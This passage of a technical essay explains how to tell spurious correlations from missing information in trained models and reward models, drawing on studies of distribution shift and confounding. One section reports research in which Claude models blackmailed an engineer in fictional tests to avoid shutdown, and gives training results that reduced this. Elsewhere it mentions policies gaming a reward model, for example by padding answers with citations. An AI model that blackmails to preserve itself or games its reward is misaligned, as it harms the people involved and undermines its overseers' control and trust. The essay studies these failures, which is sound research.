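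Trinh and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which a single trained agent asks an expert for its next action when it is uncertain. They tried five measures of uncertainty based on the probabilities the agent assigned to its possible actions, and all five improved its results across 1,000 test levels. But the agent rarely asked when it met the coin, and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking equally often but at random moments worked significantly better. A detector of unusual images did better than the uncertainty measures, but no better than random asking.

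We would expect this if the agent had learned only one goal. An agent that is sure it should go right has no reason to be uncertain when it sees a coin. The experiment therefore doesn't test the proposal to compare several candidate goals.

The *CoinRun* paper reports that another kind of agent, ACE, did go for the coin. ACE needed access to the test levels, where it kept learning without any reward information.

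### Training on reasons

Language-model agents meet situations too varied for anyone to list in advance. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic dealt with one resulting failure, in which its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether training had rewarded such behaviour by mistake, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in what the safety training covered. Nearly all of it had consisted of ordinary chats, with no cases of a model using tools to act on its own. They think the model fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

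They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas like those in the tests, with responses that avoided the unethical option. In another version, they prompted the model that wrote the responses to think about ethics, then removed this prompt before training, so that the data contained more explanation of why the option was wrong. A third dataset had no dilemmas for the AI itself. Users described their own ethical dilemmas, and the AI gave careful advice. The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over three tests:

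| Training data | Approximate size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas improved these tests' results but did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in the audits. The goals "avoid this kind of trap" and "act ethically" lead to the same behaviour in every test-like dilemma, so a model cannot tell them apart from examples of that behaviour alone. A stated reason can show which goal is intended, much as "because the box is larger" distinguished size from colour in the robot experiments.

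The drop from 15% to 3% is the clearest evidence for training on reasons, because both sets used the same kind of dilemma and had responses that avoided the unethical option. The advice data is weaker evidence because it differed in several ways at once. Its quality also mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

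In a separate experiment, training on documents about those principles and on stories of AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. More varied training also helped. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more complex instructions to ordinary safety chats, the models improved faster on the tests, even though the tools were of no use in those chats.

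Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of these methods work, and they experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They say the methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward. When they used the model that scored answers in Anthropic's RLHF training to select good responses to the dilemmas, it worked even less well than the selection that led to 15%. They believe the scoring model scored behaviour in such situations inaccurately. Adding more training cases of this kind, scored by that model, would therefore not have provided a correct reward.

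## How can one tell which error a system has, and which remedy fits it?

When Claude models blackmailed engineers in tests, Anthropic's researchers had to work out whether training had rewarded such behaviour or had never covered it. Held-out accuracy, the standard check on a trained model, can't distinguish between causes like these. A spurious correlation usually holds in the held-out cases too. Missing information looks like random noise in the labels, or may not show up at all if the judge also lacked the variable.

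A reward model with higher held-out accuracy can lead to a worse policy. Tien and colleagues trained some reward models that reached 99.5% validation accuracy but led to worse policies than models that were trained on less data and reached 98.5%. Checking which inputs a model relies on doesn't identify the cause either, since their learned rewards responded to irrelevant joint movements both when the models had all the relevant information and when the food was hidden from them. To find the cause, engineers have to change something and see how the model responds.

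### Breaking a suspected correlation

One test is to add training cases in which the suspect feature and the relevant one differ, then retrain the model. If the model stops relying on the suspect feature and predicts new cases of this kind well, its inputs already contained the relevant information, and the error was a spurious correlation. If it stops relying on the feature but its predictions get worse, the feature was probably a proxy for missing information, as citations were for accuracy in the earlier example.

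The test can give the wrong result if there are too few new cases. Having 2% separating levels helped a lot in CoinRun but wasn't enough in two maze games, so a model that still fails at 2% isn't necessarily missing information. A large network may also memorise the new cases, so the test needs fresh ones. If the judges who label the new cases lack a relevant variable themselves, the model can pass the test and still have the wrong objective.

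### Adding a suspected missing input

Engineers can also record the variable they suspect is missing, retrain with it, and compare the new model with the old one. They should compare the models on cases from a new setting, or on the policy's own behaviour, because a new nuisance variable can also improve held-out accuracy, as the car's recent path did in the driving experiment. Even then, a new input can improve the results without supplying new information, as the indicator for a successful scratch did in the robot experiment.

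If the new input doesn't help much, the reason may be that it measures the variable badly. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) shows that a linear model gives no weight to non-causal features when it has exact measurements of the causal ones, but does give them weight when those measurements contain errors. Suppose the true reward is accuracy, which has a correlation of 0.8 with citations, and both have variance 1. A fact-checking tool measures accuracy with an independent error of variance v. The best weights are then:

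weight on measured accuracy = 0.36 / (0.36 + v)

weight on citations = 0.8v / (0.36 + v)

With perfect measurement, the weights on accuracy and its spurious correlate are 1 and 0. When the measurement error has variance v = 0.36, they are 0.5 and 0.4. As v grows, they approach 0 and 0.8, the same as if the data had no column for accuracy. Measuring a variable badly therefore has some of the same effect as omitting it, because part of its weight shifts to a spurious correlate.

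### Giving judges the learner's view

People who know the task can check whether the inputs are sufficient. One group sees only what the learner receives, another sees the full record, and both judge the same cases. If the two groups agree, the inputs probably contain what the learner needs. For example, people who know birds can identify a waterbird in a photograph whatever the background. A model that still gets such cases wrong has probably learned a misleading pattern. If members of the first group disagree among themselves on cases that the second group easily agrees on, the inputs lack something. For example, a driving instructor watching silent video could not tell when a driver will brake for a horn.

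Fully informed judges may still disagree about identical inputs because their tastes differ or because each judge is inconsistent. Asking the same person twice helps separate the two. Agreement can also mislead, since judges who all guess accuracy from citations will make the same mistakes. The full record should therefore include the eventual outcome where possible. The test is also less reliable for inputs that people read badly, such as long logs or raw sensor readings, because a model might extract more from them than a person can.

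### Testing for hidden dependence

Sometimes nobody can name the missing variable. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) explains that a single dataset generally cannot show whether hidden confounding is present, but that data from several environments, such as hospitals, can under certain assumptions. Let T be a patient's treatment, Y the outcome and X the recorded characteristics. For two patients i and j from the same hospital, the paper proves under those assumptions that a hidden confounder of treatment and outcome exists if and only if Tⱼ still helps predict Yᵢ once Tᵢ, Xᵢ and Xⱼ are known.

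One patient's treatment can help predict the outcome of another patient at the same hospital. Suppose poverty makes patients less likely to receive a drug and less likely to recover, but the data don't record who is poor. If patient j did not get the drug, the hospital is more likely to serve a poor area, so patient i is more likely to be poor and less likely to recover.

The theorem assumes that the environments share a causal graph and that the causal mechanisms vary independently across them. The test may falsely report a confounder if hospitals that prescribe the drug more often also have better nurses, and it can miss a real one if the hospitals don't differ at all. In simulations it was usually correct, particularly when the confounding was strong. It detects only hidden variables that affect both treatment and outcome, so it will miss one that affects only the outcome, even though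 such a variable limits how well any model can predict.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy

A model often does worse in a new place, and the way it does worse gives a clue to the cause. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the loss of accuracy into a part from changed inputs and a part from a changed relation between inputs and outcome. Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average loss on input x in each. The relation can only be compared on inputs that occur in both places, so the method defines a shared distribution S, whose density is proportional to

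p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

The total increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

1. E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], from a harder mix of familiar inputs.
2. E_S[R_Q − R_P], from a changed relation on shared inputs.
3. E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], from inputs that were rare or absent in training.

For example, suppose 80% of people in the training data are young and 20% are old, and these shares are reversed where the model is used. The shared distribution is then half young and half old. The model's error rate for young people is 10% in both places, but its error rate for old people is 30% in training and 40% in use. Its overall error rate rises from 14% to 34%. Of this 20-point increase, the first term accounts for 6 points, the second for 5 and the third for 9.

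With many inputs, nobody can calculate the densities directly. Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which dataset a case came from, and give the most weight to cases it can't confidently assign to one dataset. The method needs some labelled cases from the new place, though fewer than training a new model would.

The researchers tested the method on a model that predicted employment from census data, with education deliberately left out. Trained in West Virginia, the model was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in how the inputs related to employment. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

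They also trained models on samples with too many young people. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the third term was the largest, and collecting data from all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When older people were present but rare, the first term was larger than before, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

A pure spurious-correlation error should appear in the terms for changed inputs. If a new set of photographs shows more waterbirds on land, the images have changed, but any given image still shows the same kind of bird. Leaving out education changed the relation between features and employment, because people with the same recorded features had different chances of being employed in the two states.

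This reading holds only if the analysis uses everything the learner receives. Cai and colleagues also applied the method to networks' internal features, using satellite images from before 2013 and from 2016 onwards. One network was trained to produce similar features in both periods. It lost less accuracy from changed features than an ordinary network did, but much more from a changed relation, and it was no more accurate overall. In that analysis, a changed relation could mean that the images lacked some information or that the network had discarded it.

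### How often the relation changes in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), applied this method to census and traffic data. They looked at 169 pairs of training and test settings in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. In 87.2% of the pairs, a changed relation accounted for more than half of the loss, though the paper's introduction gives the share "primarily" due to it as 80%. The table shows the settings they examined most closely. The last column measures how well accuracy in the training setting predicted accuracy in the new one, across many models (1 is perfect):

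| Prediction and change of setting | Loss of accuracy | Share from changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
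| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Held-out accuracy was a fairly good guide in the last two settings, where the inputs accounted for most of the change. It was much less useful in the others.

To investigate the loss in Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues fitted one income model to each place and used a small decision tree to find the people for whom the two models' predictions differed most. They were mainly college-educated people in occupations such as management and education. Because Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico, the researchers suspected that language mattered and added English proficiency from the original census survey. The loss fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. Accuracy in California rose only from 81.4% to 81.5%, so testing there would not have revealed that the variable was missing.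 Adding the same variable brought no significant improvement when the model was applied to South Dakota.

They also tried collecting data from Puerto Rico. Adding 250 labelled cases from the group where the two models disagreed improved accuracy more than adding 250 random ones. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 revision of the study, Wang, Liu and colleagues extended the comparison to eight datasets and 45 methods. Changed relations were still the most common kind of shift, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

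### Why a changed relation is not proof of a hidden variable

If a hidden variable affects the outcome and is distributed differently in two places, the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome will usually differ too. But Cai and colleagues list other possible causes of such a difference, including changes in measurement error and in people's behaviour. In the income task, which predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, the same job may pay differently in two places because the cost of living differs. The local price level could be called a hidden variable, but even if it were recorded, a model trained only on California could not learn its effect, because it would have the same value in every row.

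Liu and colleagues conjecture that missing features cause the changed relations in tables, since tables often omit economic and political conditions. They expect changed relations to be less common in images and text, which usually contain most of what a person needs to label them. The result for English proficiency supports the conjecture in one case.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) measures shifts in the inputs, in the outcomes and in the relation between them in eight tabular datasets, and treats these shifts as evidence of hidden confounding. Other changes can produce the same shifts, so the measurements don't establish confounding. The estimates of how the relation changed also look unreliable. For seven datasets, the estimated information that the environment adds about the outcome is between 1.88 and 2.13, but a yes-or-no outcome can carry at most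 one bit.

Conversely, a relation can stay the same across settings even though a variable is missing. If every hospital sends pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, the misleading link between asthma and low risk will look equally reliable at all of them.

### Which remedies work on which error

| Remedy | Spurious-correlation error | Missing-information error |
|---|---|---|
| More data of the same kind | Helps if some cases separate the features, since the learner then sees more of them | Does not remove the error, because the learner only estimates the same incomplete fit more precisely |
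| Decorrelated data | Usually the most direct remedy, because it supplies the missing cases | Removes misleading weight from a correlate but doesn't reveal the hidden variable |
| Fewer inputs | Works if the input is irrelevant, but not if the misleading pattern involves a necessary one | Can do harm by removing the only clue to the hidden variable |
| More inputs | Can do harm by adding new correlates, though a ready-made version of a complex feature may help | Works if the input measures the hidden variable well and the labels reflect it |
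| Invariance penalties | Can work if the correlation varies across enough environments | Unreliable, because the recorded inputs may have no stable relation to the outcome |
| Use of history | Often does harm in imitation, because history reveals the expert's last action | Helps if the hidden variable persists and leaves traces |
| On-policy expert queries | Work well, because they cover situations the learner's own mistakes lead to | Correct false cues, but the learner still needs some way to detect the hidden variable |
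| Modelling the hidden variable | Unnecessary, because the deciding variables are already recorded | Works if the data and assumptions determine its effect, as with some models of a judge's beliefs |
| Cautious optimisation | Limits how far a policy can exploit the wrong feature, but doesn't correct the objective | Also limits the damage, and can avoid options that some hidden group would strongly dislike |
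| Better-informed judges | Add little if the judges already see what matters, though their reasons can show which feature counts | Essential if the judges lack the variable, but the learner may need it as an input too |

### Whether to add inputs or remove them

The remedies conflict most over which inputs to include. Adding an input can supply missing information, but it can also introduce a new spurious correlate. Removing a correlate can make a model more robust, but it can also discard the only proxy for an unrecorded variable.

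Evidence from prediction tasks favours keeping inputs. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models on 16 tabular tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they compared the full set of features with a strict set that almost certainly affect the outcome and a wider set that plausibly affect it. For diabetes, the strict set included education and past smoking, the wider set added obesity and diet, and the full set also included conditions that diabetes can cause, such as hypertension. In every task, models with all the features were more accurate than models with only causal ones, in both familiar and new settings.

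The strict sets were sometimes tiny, with only 5 of 7,491 features in two hospital tasks, so the comparison partly reflects how much information each model had. Reddy and colleagues used the same three levels of selection on their tabular datasets. The table gives average accuracy in new settings, without tuning each method. VREX is a method that penalises differences in loss between environments:

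| Method | Strictly causal features | Plausibly causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREX | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For four of the five methods, most of the gain came from the plausibly causal features. Adding the rest slightly reduced accuracy for three of them. These results are a better argument against choosing features too strictly than for including every feature.

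Reddy and colleagues attribute the value of extra features to hidden confounding. In a simulated example, the outcome rises with the input in every environment, but a model fitted to the pooled data predicts that it falls. Models trained with invariant risk minimisation, VREX and group DRO made a similar error. Giving the model summary statistics of the input in each environment corrected the direction, and adding a proxy for the hidden confounder improved predictions further.

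A short calculation shows when a proxy is worth keeping. Suppose the outcome is a hidden variable u, the learner has only a proxy z, and both have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is ρ in training and ρ′ in use. The learner predicts ρz, so the variance of its error in use is

1 − 2ρρ′ + ρ²

Without the proxy, the error variance is 1, so keeping the proxy is better as long as ρ′ is more than half of ρ. If the correlation was 0.8 in training, the proxy helps until the correlation falls to 0.4. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features also do better only after a strong shift.

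Optimisation can cause such a shift, as when a policy pads an answer with citations. A proxy that improves predictions about existing cases may therefore be dangerous in a reward model. Moving a predictor to another state may weaken a correlation only moderately, so the tabular results don't show that a reward model should keep every useful correlate.

When the new setting is known, a few labelled cases from it can help decide which remedy fits. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in a new group of patients. A model could use only the causes of the disease, or also a symptom whose relation to the disease may have changed. The researchers train a candidate model on each set of features, then use labelled cases from the new group to choose between the models or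 combine them.

For linear regression, they prove that the number of labelled cases needed is roughly proportional to log(M)/Δ, where M is the number of candidates and Δ is the gap in error between the best candidate and the others. This assumes plenty of training data and a limited shift in the inputs. Simple cross-validation may need a number proportional to 1/Δ². Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 would require about a hundred cases at the first rate and ten thousand at the second. If the gap is too small for the available cases, no method can reliably find the better candidate, but choosing the wrong one then adds little error.

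### An order of steps for mixed cases

Many systems may have both errors at once. The following order is an inference from the evidence above, and not a procedure that anyone has tested as a whole:

1. List what the judge, the learner and the final policy can each observe. Compare judgements based on the learner's inputs with judgements based on the full record.
2. If the judges lack something important, correct the labels first. Otherwise, every later improvement will fit the model more closely to the wrong verdicts.
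3. Give the learner the missing variable, or the best available measurement of it. If the policy needs the variable to act, give it to the policy too.
4. Collect cases that separate the new input from its correlates. Doing this before step 3 could waste the effort, because the new cases would also lack the missing variable.
5. Try removing suspect inputs one at a time, and judge each removal by results in a new setting or by the policy's behaviour. Be quicker to remove an input that the policy can manipulate.
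6. Optimise cautiously, have informed judges examine what the policy does, and add those cases to the training data.

If nobody can record the missing variable, steps 3 and 4 can at best provide a proxy and limit the learner's reliance on that proxy. A person who can observe the variable should make the decisions that depend on it. In the pneumonia example, a doctor who knows why patients with asthma did well can admit them even when the model recommends sending them home.
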